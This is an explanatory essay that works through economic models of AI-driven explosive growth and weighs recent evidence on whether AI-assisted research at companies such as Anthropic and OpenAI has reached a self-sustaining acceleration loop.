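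For chips, they set r at 5. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the research effort behind Moore's Law grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. The same increase in effort has therefore produced roughly five times as many doublings in chips as in software.

In other research, r is only 0.32. Better technology raises output, and the capital stock again grows to match, so the gain in output is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, times fA.

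Each of these gains adds to AI labour. Growth is explosive if together they return more than the original 1 per cent:

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.53fA > 1

The table works through three cases.

| Tasks AI takes over | Output | Software | Chips | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research, none elsewhere | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
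| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, roughly 13 per cent is enough to bring the total to 1, where progress is steady. Chip research supplies two thirds of that total. If AI does only software research, it has to do all of it to reach 1. A small amount of automation elsewhere then raises the total above 1, and progress accelerates.

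Automating all research except software and chips gives a value of only 0.53. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research may not transform growth unless machines also take over production. Chips are the exception in this model, since automating just over 20 per cent of chip research would be enough on its own.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production. The condition above implies that it has five times the effect. Ten is close to the ratio between the effects for chip research and other research.

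The loops still raise growth below the threshold. The next table applies the same coefficients to an economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. It assumes that the number of human workers and researchers keeps growing as before.

| Tasks AI takes over in every sector | Total | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.30 | 2.7% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 7.3% |
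| 12% | 0.90 | 18% |

Automating the first 4 per cent of tasks adds less than one percentage point to growth, while going from 10 to 12 per cent adds more than ten points. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles long-run growth. If they are right, the effects of early automation will be a poor guide to the effects of later automation. But an economy takes a long time to reach its long-run growth rate, especially near the threshold, so growth is unlikely to reach 18 per cent soon after AI automates 12 per cent of tasks.

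### From a threshold to a date

Passing the threshold does not mean that growth is fast. Davidson and colleagues note that just above it, output could take many decades to reach a singularity, the date at which the mathematics makes it infinite. Their simulations, which they calibrate to recent trends in AI, give these dates:

| Tasks AI takes over | Total | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
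| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

(One passage in the paper gives the 16 and the 9 the other way round, but more automation cannot delay the result.)

Rapid growth begins sooner in the case with full software automation, although its total is lower than that of the 20 per cent case. The total determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed also depends on how fast each feedback loop was already producing growth. Software efficiency has been growing far faster than the wider economy, where output takes decades to double.

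The six years start when AI can do all software research, not today. Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the model, said in an interview that full automation of AI research could bring a singularity "within as little as three years" (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Six years is the better figure to use because the published abstract states the assumptions behind it.

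In other models, very fast growth requires far more automation. In simulations from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI does 30 per cent of tasks, but growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 per cent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. These results describe how much AI does by the time growth is already fast, so they don't contradict the 13 per cent threshold. But they suggest that the threshold is a poor guide to when people would notice faster growth, which is what most people would want to know.

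The result for software depends less on r than it did with fixed chips. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else, the other loops contribute 0.33, so an r of 0.67 would meet the condition. Even the chess estimate of 0.83 is higher. But the condition has no separate term for experimental compute. If experiments limit software research, AI labour contributes less than the formula implies, and the coefficient of 1 on fS is too high.

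### How long it takes to go round a loop

In the third case, chips account for about three quarters of the 0.33 that raises the total above 1. This is a problem for a six-year forecast because better chips, unlike better software, usually take years to reach the companies that use them.

Ord shows that such waits change the kind of growth that is possible. He calls the time needed to complete a loop once its generation time. It may be seconds for changes to the software tools around an AI model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Most models of explosive growth, including the research equation used earlier, treat improvement as continuous and so have no generation time.

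Ord illustrates the role of time with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that nobody can build and equip a chip factory in less than a year. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes a year, until there is nothing left to improve. Computers are eight times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after ten. This is still extraordinary, but growth stops accelerating in the third year and there is no singularity.

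Ord proves more generally that if generation time has a minimum above zero, no amount of improvement per round can make growth infinite in finite time. He expects an explosion to speed up while companies can still shorten each round, then continue at a fast but steady rate, then level off as it approaches a limit. The simulated singularities are therefore best understood as a sign that growth would become very fast within that period.

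AI could design better chips for existing factories, which takes less time than inventing a new way to make chips. But the historical r of 5 includes both kinds of progress, and there is no reason to expect the faster kind to deliver five times as much improvement by itself.

### If some tasks hold back the rest

The low thresholds assume that no task is a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI.

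The history of chips is a reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Software has surely taken over more than a fifth of the work engineers did when they drew circuits by hand. If r is 5, that should have made progress in chips accelerate without any growth in research staff. Instead, companies needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's Law going. The tasks left to people may have become bottlenecks, or r may be well below 5, because measured research effort leaves out the help that engineers got from their computers. If r for chips were 1, as for software, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 28 per cent.

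Bottlenecks weaken the feedback loops as AI labour becomes abundant, an effect Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, automating any fixed share of tasks below 100 per cent cannot sustain explosive growth.

Automation can offset the dampening if it keeps advancing. The necessary speed follows from the crowding effect in the ten-task workshop, where people move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do. For effort in a sector to grow as fast as AI labour, with a constant number of people, h must fall at this rate:

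rate of fall in h = (1−σ) × growth rate of AI labour

With σ at 0.3, AI has to take over 38 per cent of the remaining human tasks every time AI labour doubles for the sector to expand as though people were no longer needed. People would still do some of the work.

Slower automation has a partial effect. Let θ (theta) be the actual rate of fall in h divided by the rate in the formula, up to a maximum of one. In the long run, each 1 per cent of extra AI labour then raises effort in that sector by θ per cent. This is the role that f played before, so the condition becomes

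θY + θS + 5θH + 0.53θA > 1

The 13 per cent threshold also applies to how fast AI advances. AI has to advance in every sector at 13 per cent of the full rate, which means taking over about 6 per cent of the remaining human tasks each time AI labour doubles.

The required pace of automation depends on how fast AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing doubles every seven months and that software efficiency triples every year. Together these would multiply AI labour about tenfold a year, and AI would then have to take over 19 per cent of the remaining human tasks annually. If AI labour only doubled each year, the required rate would be 6 per cent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the actual rate since 1950 has been 1.7 per cent a year in American business as a whole and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. The gap between the required and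 actual rates is also the main reason why growth rises so slowly in their simulation when automation continues at its past pace.

The condition also requires automation to become complete eventually. Every doubling of AI labour must remove a further part of the human tasks, and a singularity would involve infinitely many doublings, so h must reach zero by the date of the singularity. If people kept even 1 per cent of the essential tasks for ever, the acceleration would end, though effort could grow a great deal first. With σ at 0.3, going from no automation to 99 per cent would raise effort about 700-fold if everyone could move to the remaining tasks.

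Davidson and colleagues say in their abstract that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That is correct, but while their model shows what speed would be sufficient, it gives little reason to expect automation to reach it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point indirect, and add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

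### Who pays for the chips

The economic loop works only if people buy what AI produces and companies spend the proceeds on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in this loop can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. A company can buy more chips as its revenue grows, even if GDP hardly changes, and this is already happening.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up three effects:

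- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data.
- The same money pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain leads to further gains of 0.7 per cent through algorithms, 0.2 per cent through training and data, and 0.2 per cent through research computing. The total is 1.1 per cent, which is more than the original gain, so progress accelerates. It would fade with the gain from algorithms alone. If the effect through training and data were large enough, progress could accelerate without any improvement in algorithms.

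Nobody has measured these effects well. Cunningham and colleagues list five new quantities that the economic loops require, and they find little direct evidence on how much a more capable AI raises GDP. Revenue is easier to observe, and for most AI companies it has roughly tripled each year. Revenue understates the benefit, because users often value AI at more than they pay for it, but companies cannot use that extra value to buy chips.

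Investors currently pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken suddenly if those expectations fell. It also cannot continue at its present pace for long unless AI raises GDP growth. Cole reports that investment in AI has grown 2.5-fold a year for two years. Five more years of this would multiply it almost 100-fold, which no economy growing by 2 per cent a year could pay for.

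Local politics can also break the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Moll and Imas think forecasts of explosive growth go wrong in the step from capable AI to a larger economy. They accept that standard growth models can easily produce such growth, but they think double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy and accelerate research. Consumers must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on personal services or scarce goods. Firms must find enough buyers to make investment worthwhile, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. The model of Davidson and colleagues mostly assumes that the demand conditions hold, because extra output in the model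 automatically finances more AI.

This list is a persuasive case against confident forecasts, but its five conditions are not independent. Fast automation would make investment more attractive, for instance, so all five are more likely to hold than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. Moll and Imas have bet money that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

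### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research might also accelerate without raising economic output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Better AI needs only the narrow capabilities to find better algorithms. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, fS would then approach one while the other shares stayed close to zero, so the outcome would depend only on whether r for software exceeded 1.

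In the earlier example of a company with an r of 1.5, AI does all the research and each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The first doubling might make the company's AI 10 per cent better at economically useful work, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. After ten doublings, the software would be about 1,000 times as efficient, but the AI would be only 21 per cent better at that work. Broad capabilities would also accelerate only if each doubling brought at least 87 per cent as much improvement as the last.

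This split is plausible because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in areas such as software, mathematics and games. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at work whose quality is hard to rate.

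He also warns that a measure of AI can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system's failure rate falls from one task in 100 to one in a million, the average number of tasks between failures rises 10,000-fold, while its success rate rises from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. If the system never failed, the number of tasks between failures would be infinite, yet it might still be unable to do anything outside that set of tasks.

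National statistics fit this picture so far. They show little effect from AI, although Korinek told Cole that by some measures AI production was growing by more than 2,000 per cent a year. But the statistics would look much the same if AI already had broad capabilities and firms were slow to use them. Better GDP data will not show which explanation is right, but trials of AI on ordinary work in firms that have already reorganised around it might.

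The gap between narrow and broad capabilities could also close quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system searching for higher benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost any job. Chip design is another possible route, since engineers can simulate many designs before anyone builds them. If narrow capabilities could automate even 5 per cent of chip research, the coefficient of 5 would turn that into a quarter of what explosive growth requires, provided factories could keep up.

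## How close AI research is to the self-sustaining point

AI companies have begun publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate how close AI research was to sustaining its own acceleration. They concluded that the research had probably not reached that point but was getting closer.

### The September calibration

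The feedback loop they measure has three steps. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

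Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the returns to research, r, are about 1. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips.

The 6.5 measures how capability responds to better algorithms. Models trained with 1 per cent more computing score about 0.065 points higher, and doubling the computing adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

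There is almost no direct evidence on the middle number. To meet the condition, each point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. (The match is loose, because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.)

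Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of 0.56. A 1 per cent improvement in software then leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If staff and computing kept growing as before, progress would accelerate until it was 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, then continue at that rate.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, with gains per point on a logarithmic scale.

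| Assumption | Gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 |
| The true uplift is twofold | 4% | 0.28 |
| Human labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| The whole uplift came from the last 8 points | 17% | 1.13 |
| Software efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 9% | 0.21 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list. The results range from 0.19 to 1.18, so the calibration supports little more than the claim that AI research is probably below the threshold.

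The fourth row matters most for the near future. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the loop would already be above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate the gain per point, which makes the threshold look further away:

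gain per point = value of a point in extra AI workers × share of research spending used to run AI workers

Older estimates imply that one more point is worth the same as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. To reach 0.15, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower. No company publishes the share it spends this way. At OpenAI the share has been growing very quickly, but it started very small.

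### How much faster researchers say they are

The fourfold uplift is a self-reported figure from Anthropic's staff, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well and could use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

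According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the slowdown has ended and newer models make developers materially faster, though the trial method has run into problems. The trials need people who will do some of their work without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the least reason to agree.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion as those developers, their estimated fourfold uplift would be about 2.7-fold and the loop strength would fall to 0.40. Nobody knows whether the bias has stayed the same size.

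Most later evidence consists of surveys, several of them from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The forum user wunan quotes a summary of an early one in *wunan's Shortform*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the two most recent results, which come from informal polls and interviews.

| Who answered | Reported uplift |
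|---|---|
| Heavy users at Anthropic, earlier system card | median 2, mean above 3 |
| Anthropic staff with Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4 |
| Technical workers in METR's survey, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic staff with Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6 |
| Anthropic staff with its best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |

The upward trend is clear, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

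People may also count work they would never have done by hand. A researcher who asks AI for ten charts when one would have been enough has saved the time it would take to make the other nine by hand, but has not done ten times as much research. METR's *Notes* describe how METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, but they present the result only as an upper limit on the gain.

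The loop depends on how much the uplift grows with each additional point a model scores. If the rise from 6 to 12 were a real doubling of research effort, it would meet the condition only if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points more than Mythos 5.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than twofold for individual researchers. Others at METR disagree.

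To illustrate the disagreement, suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If the two combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code makes each researcher 2.8 times as productive. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code.

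An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, unless much of the extra code adds little, which is quite possible. One reply to Kwa suggests that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Code also varies in quality, and METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass one popular benchmark's automatic tests.

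The gain shrinks again for the company as a whole, because research also needs experiments. If human labour has a weight of one third in research effort, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive raise total effort by only 41 per cent. If p, which measures the gain from more simultaneous effort, is 0.6, progress becomes 23 per cent faster. So an eightfold increase in code can lead to a fairly ordinary increase in the pace of research. AI that also chose better experiments would speed up research more, but a count of merged code would not show this.

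### Research without close supervision

The share of research that AI does with little help is closer to what the theory requires. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

This is very fast, but if r is 1, AI would have to do all the research to sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Even if r is 1.5, it would have to do two thirds.

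The human share also fell too slowly if some tasks are bottlenecks. It fell by a quarter in those five months, from 99 to 74 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and AI labour grows tenfold a year, the share would have had to halve for effort to grow as if people were no longer needed.

The 26 per cent measures AI's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress, since AI might be taking over mostly routine tasks. It can also do some harder ones. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. On well-defined optimisation problems, models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

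Inventing a major new method seems harder still. In METR's NanoGPT test, even the best agents gained only 1 to 1.5 per cent, mostly by adjusting settings. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many were not very original. The maintainer did praise one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

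This is one contest with a small model, and the agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily. But if people stopped supplying original methods, AI would have to supply them regularly. The result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because AI can do a great deal of research work while people supply most of the important ideas.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers similar evidence, comparing forecasts with OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam concludes that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a benchmark trend, but these forecasts were for very fast growth, so growth could fall short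 of them and still be fast.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

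They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to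 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

So staff felt twelve times as productive, while their company progressed about twice as fast as before. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

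The pace can double even if the loop is below 1. The September estimate of 0.56 implies that progress would eventually become 2.3 times as fast. With p at 0.6, a loop of that strength raises the pace by about 37 per cent in the first year and takes more than three years to double it. Anthropic's pace doubled in about one year, so either the loop had become stronger than 0.56 or something else was also raising the pace. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, so they must be at least part of the explanation.

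### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a sharper change. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. The model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens.

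Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one. The acceleration is more striking because each further reduction in loss normally requires a larger increase in computing than the last.

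But research did not become seven times as fast. The old rate is low because OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out only months apart, yet the gap between them is about 0.08, more than the old rate would produce in three years. The first line therefore averages one early jump with a long flat stretch, and dividing by such a low rate makes any recovery look very large.

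Capability kept rising while pretraining loss was flat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

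Part of the curve's shape could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi reports this concern from Ord but doubts that it explains the result. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could be a problem because longer tokens are harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some progress during the flat years, but it could hardly account for the steep fall in 2026.

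### AI labour, compute or human effort

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for OpenAI's record that involves little help from AI. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but its researchers kept having ideas. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human work to its models at once, and it also had far more computing power available than its earlier training runs had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

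The backlog is the most convincing explanation for the sudden bend in the curve. It fits the date of the bend and the flat years before it, and it agrees with OpenAI's statement that automation played the smaller part. If this explanation is right, loss will fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without another large increase in computing, the explanation will be much less convincing.

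OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. These contributions came after the bend, so they cannot have caused it, but they might help the fall continue.

Zvi quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so the cause was probably better methods or better data.

That does not show how much people, AI and experiments each contributed to the improvements. Compute may still have mattered a great deal, because a company can train fairly small models but use an enormous number of chips to work out how to train them.

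METR's 80 per cent is the only available estimate of AI's contribution. The people who made it saw data that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but they call it a guess. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

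The evidence since September makes it likely that the loop is stronger than 0.56, at least at Anthropic, but does not show that it has passed 1. OpenAI's record is weak evidence about the loop, because most of the change probably came from human research and compute. Anthropic's doubled pace is stronger evidence, but a single doubling could happen with the loop above or below 1.

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, also judge that productivity gains are probably approaching the self-sustaining point but have not yet reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. That threshold is based on how much AI has accelerated progress, so a company can cross it while its feedback loop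 is still below 1.

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If the conclusion is right, the gain per point could keep rising, and the September verdict could soon be out of date.

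### The data that would settle it

AI companies could answer much of this question with figures they already have or could collect. The most useful would be:

- how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each part is growing
- the training compute and algorithmic efficiency of models since 2024, which would separate better methods from larger training runs
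- the share of technical advances that AI produced, weighted by how much each one improved the models
- how much more research people complete with a new model than with the previous one

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure the missing number, the benefit from extra capability, directly. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams and leave the other half with the old one. If the models were one point apart, the teams with the new model would have to get only 15 per cent more done to reach the threshold, which would be easy to miss among teams working on different problems. If the models were five points apart, those teams would have to get a little more than twice as much done. That would be much easier to detect, but the company would have to withhold its best model from half of its researchers for months.

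The trial would also have to measure research results rather than code written or hours saved. Both groups would need the same experimental compute, because otherwise the teams with the better model might get more results simply by using more chips.

Some of the data on the other items already exist. According to Zvi's summary, METR could examine the history of algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic, spending on AI agents and records of which staff were responsible for which advances. Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster.

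That is a reasonable objection to publishing details, but a much weaker one to publishing totals, such as the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors, who could check the more sensitive figures without passing them to competitors.
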